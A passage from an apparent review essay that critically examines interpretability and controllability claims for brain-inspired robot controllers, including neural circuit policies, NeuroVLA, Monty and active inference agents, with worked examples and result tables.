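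The method measures whether two activities change together, which can happen because one drives the other or because something else drives both. Nobody silenced a neuron to see whether the rover stopped turning right. Some of the result also follows from the set-up. Hasani and colleagues assigned AVA to the motors for turning right and moving forward, and AVB to those for turning left and moving forward. It is reassuring that AVA is active during right turns, but they could have expected this before any training.

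The neurons' known functions in the worm were little help in interpreting the rover's circuit. AVA drives reversal in the worm, but forward motion and right turns in the rover. PLM, a touch sensor at the worm's rear, received one of the rover's map coordinates. Retraining and rewiring the inputs and outputs had changed the neurons' functions, so an engineer who predicted the rover's behaviour from the worm's biology would have been wrong about nearly every neuron. The engineer could still read the circuit, as they could any circuit of 11 neurons with labelled inputs and outputs.

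### Nineteen neurons behind a camera

Much of the same team then applied the approach to driving. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani, Amini and colleagues trained a network with 19 control neurons and 253 synapses to steer a car from camera images. This design, the neural circuit policy (NCP), is the best-known brain-inspired controller whose developers present it as interpretable.

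An NCP has four layers: sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons. Signals run mostly forwards, with feedback loops among the command neurons. According to *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), which also applied the design to driving, this layout leaves out close to 90% of the possible connections. The worm supplies only the template. Designers choose how many neurons each layer has and how many synapses each neuron gets, and no neuron in the network corresponds to a particular cell in the worm.

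The neurons are of a type known as liquid time-constant neurons. For a single neuron with state x, the equation is

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f] x + f A

where τ is a fixed time constant, A is a fixed level, and f is a learned function of the inputs and the network's current state. It has the same form as the worm equation above, if the resting voltage is set to zero: f does the work of the open synapses and A is the voltage they pull towards. With f held steady, x settles at τfA/(1 + τf) and gets there with an effective time constant of τ/(1 + τf). Take τ as one second. When f is 0, x decays towards zero with a time constant of one second. When f is 4, x heads for 0.8A with a time constant of a fifth of a second. So a strong input changes both where the neuron is going and how quickly it responds, which is why the time constant is "liquid". Someone inspecting the network can plot the time constant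 as well as the activity, and in the rover circuit AVA was one of two neurons whose time constants varied most.

In the lane-keeping test, the 2020 team compared the NCP with a convolutional network (the standard type for images), an LSTM (a recurrent network with gated memory) and an older continuous-time recurrent network. The networks drove first without noise and then with increasing noise. The LSTM did best on recorded driving data but failed to drive properly with noise, whereas the team reports that the NCP was more robust than much larger networks.

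They made stronger claims about interpretability. AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) quotes Ramin Hasani as saying that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified", and that this is impossible for larger deep learning models. The supporting figures plot each neuron's activity against the steering output, for 13 NCP cells and 64 LSTM cells, and map each neuron's activity as the car drives. Thirteen plots are easier to take in than 64, but the networks differ in both size and type, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A plot of a cell's activity during a turn also shows the cell's role only if the turn depends on that cell's activity.

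A convolutional network also reduces each camera image to 32 numbers before the 19 neurons receive it. Yuan (2020), reporting on the work for the news site Synced, writes that the NCP's control part is 970 times sparser than the LSTM's, but the complete system is only 63 times smaller than the convolutional network it was compared with. The baselines differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the image layers are not small.

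*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) lists the size of every layer in a later driving NCP, which allows a closer estimate. The five convolutional layers have about 104,000 weights. They pass 1,280 features to the controller, which has 20 interneurons, 8 command neurons and 2 motor neurons. If each feature feeds four interneurons, as the listed settings imply, the controller has about 5,200 connections, of which roughly 5,100 bring in image features. About 110 connections run among the neurons that people inspect, or around one in a thousand of the weights and connections in the whole system.

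Suppose such a car steers towards a shadow. An engineer might find activity in a command neuron that usually responds when the car is too far to the left, and conclude that the controller reacted correctly to a wrong estimate of position. This usefully narrows the search, but the cause lies in the convolutional layers, an ordinary end-to-end learned network whose features have no names. MIT CSAIL's press release *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* asserts that humans can understand the system and needn't regard it as a black box, which is too strong a claim for the whole path from camera to steering wheel.

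### A swimmer with four weights

Bhattasali, Zador and Engel (2022), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Embodied Control*, built a controller with no image network and very few trainable parameters. They translated the worm's swimming circuits into a network for a simulated swimmer, a chain of six rigid links with five joints. The worm moves by sending a wave of bending down its body. Neurons in each segment sense how far the segment ahead has bent, contract the muscle on the same side, and relax the muscle on the other.

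The network repeats this arrangement at every joint, once for each side of the body:

- neuron activity = f(w₁ × bend of the previous joint towards this side)
- muscle activity = f(w₂ × neuron on this side − w₃ × neuron on the other side)
- joint acceleration = muscle on one side − muscle on the other, each capped at 1

The first joint has no joint ahead of it, so an oscillator drives it through a fourth weight, w₄. All joints and both sides share the four weights. The function f sets negative totals to zero. A reader can work out on paper how a bend travels. With every weight at 1, a bend of 0.5 to the left at one joint gives the left neuron at the next joint an activity of 0.5. The left muscle then contracts by 0.5 and the right muscle stays at zero, so that joint accelerates to the left by 0.5, and the bend moves down the body.

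The comparison networks were fully connected, with between 74 and 73,226 parameters. The four-weight swimmer already swam fairly well before training, learned from much less experience, and ended up slightly below the largest network. It swam with wide, worm-like waves, so its head pointed away from its direction of travel much of the time, which lowered its reward. Bhattasali and colleagues could also add or remove joints after training, and the controller still swam without further learning, doing better on longer bodies.

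They describe the controller as interpretable, but their evidence is a video of the units' activity during swimming and the argument that sparse connections and fixed roles make this activity easier to relate to behaviour. They did not test whether people could predict or explain the controller's behaviour. This matters less than usual because the equations are short enough for a reader to understand the controller from them. The network has inputs for speed and for turning left or right, copied from the worm's steering neurons, which should make it easy to control. But it was rewarded for swimming speed in training, and they did not measure how accurately the turn signals steer the body.

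Bhattasali and colleagues took the idea for the mechanism from the worm, but their controller is readable because they understood the mechanism and wrote it down. They describe the hand-designed movement equations that roboticists have used for years as generally interpretable, and those equations need not be based on a nervous system. Writing down a controller works when the behaviour is a regular wave, but it is much harder to see how someone would write down the circuit for finding a red cup.

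### An insect-inspired agent with an arbiter

*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) describes an agent that copies the division of labour in an insect's brain but not its wiring. The agent moves on a plane and must reach food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. Separate encoders process three groups of sensor readings. One module tracks heading, as the central complex does in an insect's brain. A memory module based on the mushroom body has 512 units, only 32 of which can be active at once. A recurrent command centre combines these signals and outputs a 16-number command and probabilities for six modes of behaviour.

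Four local controllers, named "stabilize", "avoid", "approach" and "explore", then each propose a movement. An arbiter assigns the proposals weights that sum to 1, and the agent carries out the weighted average. An engineer could log these weights and see which controller had the largest weight when the agent hit a wall. None of the systems above records competing aims this directly.

Staples compared the agent with a plain feedforward network and with a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. All three had between 438,000 and 477,000 parameters, so size does not explain the results. Staples trained each from six random starting points (seeds). The average final returns, where higher is better, were −2,799 for the insect-inspired agent, −3,778 for the GRU and −4,728 for the feedforward network. The feedforward network's training had become unstable, so the GRU is the useful comparison.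 The insect-inspired agent beat the GRU by 979, about twice the standard error implied by the reported spread, which is only suggestive with six seeds. Its returns also varied more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 964 compared with 628 for the GRU.

The agents ranked in the same order in an earlier run with three seeds, but their averages were −515, −987 and −2,880. The GRU's average in that run was far better than the insect-inspired agent's in the six-seed run, and Staples doesn't explain the difference. None of the agents in the six-seed run learned the task well. The reward subtracts at least 25 points for every step spent close to the predator. If nearly all of the insect-inspired agent's losses came from this penalty, it spent around a hundred of the 256 steps in a full episode that close.

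Staples did not measure interpretability. The closest measure is the entropy of the arbiter's weights, which is zero when one controller has full control and 1.39 when all four share it equally. It was 0.046, equivalent to a weight of about 99% on a single controller. But the training objective directly rewarded low entropy, so the figure mainly shows that training met that objective. The same controller could also have dominated in every situation, in which case an engineer would learn nothing from a log of the weights. Staples accepts that selective control does not guarantee good switching between contexts. The six behaviour modes had an entropy of 1.74 out of a possible 1.79, so they were all nearly equally likely at any moment, and an observer could learn very little from them about what the agent was trying to do. The training objective had also encouraged this.

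No one checked, either, whether the controller named "avoid" avoids things. All four controllers learned together from a single reward that does not refer to their names.

### Scoring neurons with decision trees

Wang and colleagues did measure interpretability, and compared six kinds of network on the same scale. Two of the team, Hasani and Daniela Rus, had helped to invent NCPs. The other five networks were a fully connected one (FC), a GRU, an LSTM, and two continuous-time designs, ODE-RNN and CfC. CfC is a close relative of the liquid neuron that replaces its differential equation with a formula. Each network had a similar number of cells in the layer under study: 4 for balancing a pendulum, 10 for making a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run, and 8 for driving from camera images in a simulator. (The LSTM effectively had twice as many, since each of its cells stores two values.)

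The method runs the trained policy and records the true state of the world and each neuron's response. It then fits a decision tree for each neuron to predict the response from the state. Each prediction uses up to three yes-or-no tests, and each route through the tree is a rule that a person can read. For one command neuron in the pendulum NCP, the tree had five routes. Two applied when the pendulum was swinging slowly or in the negative direction. The other three applied when it was swinging faster than 0.44 in the positive direction, each for a different range of angles.

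Wang and colleagues calculated several scores from these rules. Response variance is how much a neuron's output spreads while the same rule applies, so lower is better. The mutual information gap measures how closely each rule is tied to a single neuron. If the best neuron removes 80% of the uncertainty about whether a rule applies and the next best removes 30%, the gap is 0.5, before a correction for rules that overlap. Modularity is high when a neuron carries information about one rule and little about the rest. Path accuracy is the share of conditions inferred from a neuron's response alone that were true at that moment. Logic conflict is how often rules from different neurons contradict each other.

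The table lists the best network on each score, followed by the runner-up. The pendulum and half-cheetah figures are averages over five training runs, while the driving figures have no measure of spread.

| Score | Pendulum | Half-cheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response variance (low is good) | LSTM 0.022, NCP 0.024 | NCP 0.0107, LSTM 0.0108 | NCP 0.007, FC 0.012 |
| Mutual information gap (high) | NCP 0.37, ODE-RNN 0.31 | NCP 0.22, ODE-RNN 0.19 | NCP 0.39, LSTM 0.20 |
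| Modularity (high) | NCP and GRU, 0.955 | NCP 0.979, GRU 0.971 | LSTM 0.985, GRU 0.980 |
| Path accuracy (high) | NCP 0.47, FC 0.30 | NCP 0.59, FC 0.53 | GRU 0.62, NCP 0.60 |
| Logic conflict (low) | CfC 0.16, NCP 0.20 | FC 0.10, NCP 0.11 | NCP 0.11, FC 0.14 |

The NCP has the best mutual information gap in every task and ranks first or second in nearly all other comparisons. Its rules for the half-cheetah are shorter and fewer, at 3.9 per neuron against 5.6 for the next best network, although the GRU has the simplest rules for driving. Some margins are tiny, and the modularity measure looks unreliable because the GRU's pendulum score is 0.910 in the main results but 0.955 in a later check that apparently used the same settings. Overall, the results still favour the NCP, and no other study of these small controllers scores so many designs side by side.

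A high score means that a neuron responds in a few situations that people can describe using variables they chose in advance, but the description may still be inaccurate. In the pendulum task, where the NCP had its largest lead in path accuracy, more than half of the conditions inferred from its neurons' responses were false at the time. The score also depends on how the agent behaves. In the half-cheetah task, the NCP earned the highest reward and varied least between runs. A steady gait may pass through fewer situations, which would make any network's neurons easier to fit with a small tree.

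Only an intervention can test whether a neuron's rule explains the agent's actions, and Wang and colleagues ran one on the driving NCP. From the rules, they suspected that three of the eight command neurons mattered little. Two of them mostly tracked the car's speed, and the tree had found no rule for the third. With any one of these removed, the car still completed at least 97% of its route. Removing any one of the other five cut the figure to between 3% and 29%. If they picked the three before seeing the results, this is good evidence that the rules can be used to identify unimportant neurons, since a random choice would be right once in 56 times. The test doesn't show that a neuron whose rule refers to the right side of the lane produces the steering used there, because removing that neuron made the car fail altogether. It also can't show that the NCP's rules are more trustworthy than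 an LSTM's, because they did not repeat it on the other networks.

Wang and colleagues also asked ten people to predict the car's steering. Each question showed the camera image, the rules taken from the network's neurons, and two steering angles, the real one and one pointing the opposite way. People were right 64.8% of the time with rules from the NCP and 60.3% with rules from the other networks, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rules helped, since both scores were above chance. But a person who can see the road bend to the left can guess the steering without any rules, and the study had no group that saw only the image.

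People found the NCP's rules helpful in 97% of the questions, compared with 81% for the other networks' rules. This advantage was much larger than the NCP's advantage in how accurately people predicted with the rules. For someone who has to work near a robot, having no explanation could be better than having one that raises their confidence more than their accuracy.

A more encouraging result comes from the half-cheetah, where one command neuron had two rules that seemed to correspond to stumbles, one for putting a foot down too early and one for tipping forwards. When the neuron's response fell in the range for tipping, the agent covered more ground than usual at the next step and then clearly less. Four steps later its reward was 5.0, compared with 6.7 otherwise. An operator could use the neuron as an early warning, even without knowing whether it causes the fall.

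### Small size, sparse wiring or a biological origin

Unlike large end-to-end policies, these controllers have few neurons, few connections between them, and a layout copied from an animal. Only the layout is an argument for brain-inspired design, since engineers can make any network small or sparse.

Much of what people can do with these systems depends on their small size. It let Hasani and colleagues print the activity of every neuron on one page, and let Wang and colleagues remove the command neurons one by one. Wang and colleagues also scored a Decision Transformer, a much larger pre-trained network with no biological wiring, which controlled the half-cheetah well. Its response variance (0.007) and modularity (0.981) were slightly better than the NCP's, while its mutual information gap was 0.167 against the NCP's 0.216. Its individual neurons therefore scored about as well overall. But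 the layer under study had 128 neurons, and Wang and colleagues found the resulting set of rules far harder to follow.

The NCP's wiring is the most likely reason it scored better than the other small networks. Size can't explain the difference, because those networks had about as many cells. The liquid neuron probably doesn't explain it either, because CfC uses a version of the same dynamics without the NCP's sparse layers, and its mutual information gap ranked fourth of six on the pendulum and fifth on the other two tasks. The comparison included no sparse network with a different layout, so it doesn't show whether the wiring's resemblance to a worm's matters.

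Hasani and colleagues ran a roughly similar control in 2018. They built random circuits with the same number of neurons (11) and synapses (28) as the tap-withdrawal circuit and trained them on three tasks. The only constraint on the wiring was that no synapse could feed into a sensor. The worm's circuit succeeded in 90% of training runs on the pendulum, 80% on a task where a car has to rock its way up a hill, and 73% on the half-cheetah. The random circuits succeeded in 10%, 50% and 50%. This is decent evidence that the wiring helps a very small network to learn. But a random circuit can easily lack a good path from its sensors to its motors, so any sensible layered design might also have outperformed it. Jin and colleagues used a stricter control for the fly, shuffling the connections but keeping the number at each neuron the same.

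When Bhattasali and colleagues let connections in the swimmer's sparse network take either sign, so that an excitatory synapse could become inhibitory, the network failed to learn at all. When they also filled in the missing connections, making it an ordinary dense network with layers of 12, 10 and 10 units, it learned about as well as the original. So the worm's arrangement of excitation and inhibition was essential only when the network was sparse.

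All of these controls measured how well the agents performed. Hasani and colleagues could have applied their contribution method to the random circuits as easily as to the worm's, but they report only returns for the random circuits. Isolating the effect of biological origin on interpretability would require training several networks with the same neuron equation and the same number of neurons and synapses: one with the worm's wiring, some with shuffled versions of it, and some with a layered design not based on any animal. Researchers would then use each network's rules to predict the effect of silencing a given neuron, and count how many predictions were correct.

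## Larger agents built from brain-like parts

The small controllers copied from worms do not follow instructions or recognise objects. An agent that fetches things must do both, which requires far more units than one person can inspect individually. How easy the agent is to interpret then depends on what its parts pass to each other and whether each part stores information in a form people understand. Four recent designs with parts based on theories of the brain differ considerably on both points.

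### NeuroVLA's cortex, cerebellum and spinal cord

NeuroVLA's "cortex" is Qwen-VL, a large model that other researchers trained on images and text. It receives the camera image and the instruction. A smaller network, the Q-Former, then compresses the activity of several of Qwen-VL's middle layers into a small, fixed number of vectors. Guo and colleagues call these vectors the semantic latent intention (z_sem).

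The "cerebellum" is a recurrent network. It summarizes the recent joint angles, joint speeds and contact forces, and from this summary it calculates a gate g between 0 and 1, a scale γ and a shift β. It uses these to revise each element of the intention:

z_mod = (1 + γ) × g × z_sem + β

The "spinal cord", a network of spiking neurons, converts the revised intention into movement. Its neurons keep their voltages between steps, so recent activity influences the next command. The output neurons add up their input without resetting, which smooths the motion.

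Guo and colleagues use the equation to explain how the robot could react to a collision. Suppose one element of z_sem is 0.8 and stands for moving forward. In free motion, g is 1 and γ and β are 0, so the cerebellum passes on 0.8. After a bump, γ could drop to −1 and β to −0.3, and the spinal module would receive −0.3 regardless of the planner's command.

This arithmetic is easy to follow, but the explanation assumes that the element stands for forward motion, and nothing in the training gives it that meaning. Although NeuroVLA is modular, Guo and colleagues train its three parts together, end to end, to imitate demonstrations, so errors in the final action adjust the cortex as well as the spinal module.

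Guo and colleagues visualize the system's internal activity in three ways. In one test, they kept the scene the same and changed the instruction. When the robot had to put a wine bottle on a cabinet, the Q-Former's attention fell on the bottle and later moved to the top of the cabinet. When it had to open the middle drawer, attention went to the drawer handle, although the bottle was still in view. Plots of the spinal module show that neurons for the arm's pose stayed fairly quiet while the gripper moved and the arm held still. A two-dimensional projection of the module's hidden states also separates several kinds of action. Guo and colleagues present the spinal plots as descriptive evidence and do not claim that they establish what causes the robot's performance.

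The cortex itself is no easier to interpret than an ordinary VLA, since it is a similar network trained in a similar way. The attention maps are encouraging but, like the probe results in the cup experiments, they do not show what controls the arm.

NeuroVLA does have one structural advantage. Investigators know where to intervene, because information from the camera and the instruction can reach the arm only through z_sem. They could copy z_sem from a run with the drawer instruction into a run with the bottle instruction and see whether the arm goes to the drawer. Guo and colleagues do not report such a test.

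A user can change the instruction, but the design has few other controls. The equations contain no force threshold, for example, so an engineer who wants the robot to pull back at a lighter touch would have to retrain the network or add a rule outside it.

Guo and colleagues measured performance. With the cerebellar module active, commanded acceleration fell by 32.8% to 58.0%, depending on the axis, in addition to the large fall in jerk. This is good evidence that the module smooths movement, as its name suggests, but they did not check whether it affects anything else, such as which object the robot picks. In a simulated benchmark, a spinal module that ran over several time steps succeeded more often than one that ran for a single step. After a collision, the robot began to withdraw in under 50 milliseconds, whereas one pass through the cortex takes over 200. On a special-purpose chip, the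 spinal module needed 2.19 milliseconds and 0.87 millijoules per inference. These figures exclude the cortex and cerebellum, which still run on ordinary graphics processors.

### Monty's explicit hypotheses

Monty, the first system built on the Thousand Brains Theory, stores its knowledge in a form that people can read directly. The theory holds that the neocortex consists of many similar units, called cortical columns, and that each column learns models of whole objects by tracking the position of its small sensor patch on them. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes Monty's architecture, and *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports the first measurements.

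Monty has sensor modules that convert raw readings into messages, learning modules (the counterparts of cortical columns) that store and recognise objects, and a motor system that moves the sensors. The parts exchange messages in a common format that contains a location and an orientation in space, and sometimes features such as colour or curvature. A learning module's model of a mug is a list of points, each with a location on the mug, the orientation of the surface there and any features. An engineer can plot these points and see whether the handle is missing.

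Suppose Monty has learned 77 household objects and now has a mug in front of it. Its camera covers only a 64-by-64-pixel patch, perhaps on the mug's curved side. From this patch, the sensor module extracts one location, the direction the surface faces, the directions in which it curves most and least, and a colour.

The learning module compares this message with the points it has stored for every object. For each point, it works out how the object would have to be turned for the stored surface to line up with the observed one:

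rotation of the object = observed orientation × inverse of the stored orientation

Each hypothesis consists of an object, a rotation, a location on the object and an evidence score. The scores start fairly even because a curved patch could belong to a mug, a bowl or a can.

Next the camera moves, say 3 centimetres to the right. Each hypothesis implies a different new location on the object. If the mug's handle points right, the camera should now be pointed at the handle, and if the handle is at the back, it should still be pointed at the smooth side. The module compares the new patch with the stored points near each predicted location. A match raises that hypothesis's score. A surface at the wrong angle can lower it, but a mismatch in colour can't, because the designers wanted shape to matter more than colour.

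Monty can also choose informative movements. If a mug and a soup can are the leading candidates, the learning module overlays the two models in their supposed positions and finds the point on the mug that is farthest from any point on the can. That point is usually on the handle, so the module sends the motor system a goal that brings the handle into view.

Recognition ends when the leading hypothesis is ahead of all others by a fixed margin. If that hasn't happened after a maximum number of steps, such as 500, Monty outputs the leading hypothesis. Some objects, such as bowls, look the same from several sides. If the only remaining candidates are rotations of one object and they stay much the same for about five steps, Monty reports the object as symmetric.

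An engineer can read every hypothesis and its score at any step. Monty picks its answer by comparing these scores, so the engineer knows it uses them, whereas a probe on a VLA may find information the model doesn't use. If Monty mistook a red cup for a blue one of the same shape, the engineer could trace each change in the two cups' scores to a particular patch and stored point. They might well find that shape had added equally to both scores and colour had added too little to separate them.

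The margin is a useful control, since a higher one requires more evidence and a lower one gives faster answers. Leadholm and colleagues used a single value throughout, so they did not measure how accuracy changes with the margin.

Little of this readability comes from Monty's similarity to the brain. Clay and colleagues explain that many components of the first version are deliberately not biologically constrained, partly so that people can visualize, debug and understand the system. One example they give is the explicit graphs of points in three-dimensional space. They say they may later replace such elements with "more powerful, albeit more inscrutable neural components", which could make Monty both more like a brain and harder to interpret.

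The table gives Monty's accuracy on the 77 objects, which it had learned from 14 rotations each. Leadholm and colleagues calculated rotation error only for objects that Monty identified correctly. For symmetric objects, they used the candidate rotation closest to the true one.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensor readings | 95.1% | 3° |
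| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every surface reported as blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Choosing informative movements helped only slightly in a test with a sensor that already followed the surface like a finger. It raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28.

Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, a standard type of image network. After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50% of them, against roughly 30% for a transformer trained from scratch. A transformer pretrained on 14 million other images matched Monty at naming objects but was worse at judging their rotation. They estimate that training Monty took about 528 million times less computation than training the pretrained transformer. These results suggest that a system can use explicit models that people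 can read without losing accuracy, at least on this task.

One of the experiments does bear on interpretability. When Monty classified several rotations of an object as equivalent, Leadholm and colleagues rotated its learned model of the object to each one and measured how far apart the resulting points were. The rotated models were nearly indistinguishable, so the symmetry Monty detected was generally present in its model. The model could still be wrong about the object. If Monty had no data on a mug's handle, it could classify the mug as symmetric and pass this check.

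Monty can't yet be compared with a VLA as a controller. In these experiments it worked in simulation, with one object at a time in an otherwise empty space, and its training included the correct name and rotation of each object. It moved its sensor but did not pick anything up. Leadholm and colleagues say they have not covered, among other things, moving objects, objects made of parts, or actions that change the world. A robot that fetched cups would also need to plan and grasp, and nobody has shown that the systems for doing so can be made as readable as Monty's object recognition.

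### Steering an agent through its preferences

Active inference takes in action as well as recognition, and it gives people a specific place to state what they want. An active inference agent has a model of how its surroundings work and a set of prior preferences, which are probabilities that someone assigns in advance to the states the agent should bring about. The agent considers many possible sequences of actions and favours those with a low expected free energy, G. (The literature calls each sequence a policy, but "plan" avoids confusion with the sense used so far.) For one future step, the basic formula is

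G = risk + ambiguity

risk = D_KL[ Q(s | plan) ‖ P*(s) ]

ambiguity = average over Q(s | plan) of H[ P(o | s) ]

Here Q(s | plan) is the agent's forecast of the state s that the plan will lead to, and P*(s) is the preferred distribution over states. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the forecast is from the preference, and is the sum of Q × ln(Q / P*) over all states. H is the entropy of the observations o that the agent would get in each state, and it is high when the agent would get little information from its sensors. The agent adds up G over the steps of the plan. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) also subtracts terms for how much the agent would learn about its environment by following the plan, which gives it a reason to explore.

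Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a table, but the cup may end up on the floor. If the robot reaches from the left, it succeeds 80% of the time, but its arm blocks the camera, so its reading of where the cup landed is no better than chance. If it reaches from the right, it always sees where the cup landed but succeeds only 50% of the time. A user first gives "cup on the table" a preference of 0.9 and the floor 0.1, then raises the table preference to 0.99.

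| | Ambiguity | Risk at 0.9 | Total at 0.9 | Risk at 0.99 | Total at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach from the left | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 1.12 |
| Reach from the right | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

At 0.9, the robot reaches from the right and drops half the cups, because the clear view from that side outweighs the better odds of success on the left. At 0.99, it reaches from the left. The user changed the robot's behaviour by adjusting one number, without retraining, and could have worked out the effect beforehand.

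Risk measures the distance between the forecast distribution and the preferred one, so the agent does not simply try to make the preferred state as likely as possible. If the user sets a preference of 0.9 for the cup being on the table, a plan that puts it there every time has a risk of 0.11, while a plan that drops one cup in five has a risk of only 0.04. If both plans offered an equally good view, the robot would choose the one that drops more cups. With a preference of 0.99, the reliable plan has the lower risk, at 0.01 against 0.43. A user who wants something to happen every time therefore has to put nearly all the probability on it.

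Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri tested how the choice of preferences affects behaviour. Their agents had to cross a grid of nine squares from the top left to the bottom right. The agents were always given their position, but had to learn what each action did. They evaluated up to 256 plans of four moves, only six of which reached the goal. A hard goal placed nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft goal spread it over several squares according to their distance from the target. Some agents also had goal shaping, a separate goal for each time step, so that the preferences marked out a route. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

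With hard goals and shaping, all ten agents reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft goals and shaping, they took longer to learn and still failed occasionally. Without shaping, the success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, and at least 60% of agents reached the goal in most later episodes. Soft goals did slightly better than hard ones without shaping.

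As a side effect of shaping, the agents with a marked route settled on one path and learned less about what their actions did elsewhere, while the others eventually found all six paths. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents without shaping might cope better if something blocked a path, though they did not test this.

In every group except the one with hard goals and shaping, the agents often reached the goal even though they did not rate the successful plans as clearly more probable than the failing ones. This happened because the agents add up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with each action and take the action with the highest total, instead of following the single most probable plan. An observer who looked only at the most probable plan could therefore predict failure just before the agent succeeded. The totals for each action are a better guide and are just as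 easy to print.

This experiment directly tests controllability, because the researchers deliberately changed the goals and measured both the intended effect and a side effect. But it is very small. All the agents had the same destination, and each kept its preferences throughout, so we don't know how reliably an agent would respond if someone changed its goal after training.

### Active inference in a simulated home

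*Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) applied active inference to household tasks. A simulated robot with a wheeled base and one arm had to tidy five objects, move groceries into and out of a fridge, and set a table with items from a closed drawer and a closed fridge.

The agent has a hierarchy of models, and the actions of each level set the preferences of the level below. The top model tracks whether the robot is at the pick-up location, the drop-off location or elsewhere, and whether it is holding the object, and uses this to choose a skill. A model for picking and placing keeps a list of directions from which to approach an object and tries another if a grasp fails. The lowest-level controller moves the base and arm together towards a target position and steers them away from obstacles. If the robot stops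 in front of the fridge, an engineer can look up the current skill, the estimated position of the object, the approach direction being tried and the distance from the hand to the target.

The engineer can also change the targets, the strength of the pull towards them, and the distance at which obstacles begin to push back. Two other weights set how far the wheels move to help the arm reach. These settings are readable but not independent, because the controller adds the pull of the goal to the push of the obstacles. A stronger pull should therefore also bring the robot closer to obstacles on its way. Pezzato and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and do not report how behaviour changes with each one.

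They compared the agent with the strongest of several earlier methods, which trains a separate policy for each skill by trial and error and uses a perfect task planner to order the skills.

| Task | Active inference | Separately trained skills |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying the house | 72.5% | 71% |
| Moving groceries | 77% | 64% |
| Setting the table | 50% | 29% |
| Average | 66.5% | 54.7% |

The earlier method needed 100 million training steps for each of seven skills, while Pezzato and colleagues adjusted each skill by hand over a few episodes. But they also gave their robot a floor plan and told it the state of drawers and doors. They wrote each skill as a fixed sequence of targets, and the robot navigated using A*, a standard route-finding algorithm with no basis in neuroscience. Grasping was easy in both systems because the simulator attached any object within 15 centimetres of the gripper.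 A largely readable agent can therefore compete on a demanding benchmark, but the results don't show how much of its success comes from active inference. The agent is probably readable mostly because its designers chose what each state means and wrote the skills themselves.

### What happens when the states are learned

Fujii and Murata (2025), in *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, kept the principle of expected free energy but let neural networks learn the states and actions. They trained a real robot arm on demonstrations in which a person moved balls between a dish, a pot and a pan. One network learned both fast-changing and slow-changing hidden states. Another compressed stretches of movement into a limited set of codes, which serve as abstract actions. The robot predicts the slow state that would follow each code, calculates the expected free energy for each, and carries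 out the code with the lowest value.

An engineer can still see which code the robot chose, and how much of its score came from approaching the goal and how much from gaining information. A decoder can also turn predicted states into pictures. But neither the hidden states nor the codes have names. Fujii and Murata say that each code corresponds to a meaningful behaviour, such as moving an object from the dish to the pan, but someone would have to play each code back and watch the arm to identify the behaviour. Pezzato and colleagues' robot has an entry for whether it is holding the object, whereas an investigator would need a probe to read this robot's state vector.

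Preferences are also less precise here. The user supplies a picture of the desired outcome, and the score falls with the squared difference between the predicted picture and the desired one. A picture of a ball in the pan also shows the lid and everything else in the scene, so differences in their positions lower the score too. A small ball may cover few pixels, so a misplaced lid could matter more than the ball. The user can adjust a single weight that balances reaching the goal against exploring, but can't limit the comparison to the ball.

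Fujii and Murata report high success rates across a range of tasks. They also report that their robot switches between pursuing its goal and exploring when it is uncertain, as it may be when a closed lid hides the inside of the pot. Both robots follow the same theory but differ greatly in how well a person can interpret them. Active inference specifies how an agent should weigh its options, but it doesn't require the options or the states to be ones that people have words for. Like LeCun's planner, an active inference agent can also choose badly if its model of the world is wrong.

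### Planning as geometry

A cognitive map is a layout of places or situations in the brain that an animal can use to find routes it has never taken. Yang, Maass and colleagues published a planner based on this idea in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, and it is claimed to be comparatively easy to interpret. Earlier cognitive-map networks from Wolfgang Maass's group learn to represent each situation as a point in a space with many dimensions, and each action as a step in some direction. To choose an action, the network subtracts the current point from the goal and picks the available action whose step best matches the difference.

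A two-dimensional version shows why such a planner would be easier to read than a VLA. Say the goal lies 3 units to the right of the robot and 1 unit up. The network scores each action by multiplying this difference by the action's step, so "right" (1, 0) scores 3, "up" (0, 1) scores 1 and "left" (−1, 0) scores −3. The robot goes right because that action scores highest. A person can check the choice by hand, predict that the robot will go up if someone rules out "right", and redirect it by giving it a different goal point.

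This makes the choice of action easy to interpret, but the map is harder to interpret. A network learns the positions of the points from experience, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions the individual coordinates may not mean anything. If the robot heads for the wrong cup, an engineer could use the scores to trace the error to the map but, as with OK-Robot, could not use them to explain it. The geometry is a good reason to expect a readable planner, but researchers would have to confirm this with a forecasting test or an intervention on the map.

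### How many direct tests there are

Of the four designs, only active inference was directly tested for control in the experiments described here, and that test used a grid of nine squares. The larger active inference robots were judged on what they achieved. Monty has one partial test of interpretability, the check on its reports of symmetry, alongside many measurements of accuracy, speed and computation. NeuroVLA was not tested for control or interpretability. Guo and colleagues measured its success, smoothness, reaction time and energy use. They also presented pictures of its internal activity, but did not test whether that activity drives the arm as the pictures suggest. The geometric case for the cognitive-map planner is an argument from its design rather than a test.

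## Experiments on whether modules keep separate jobs

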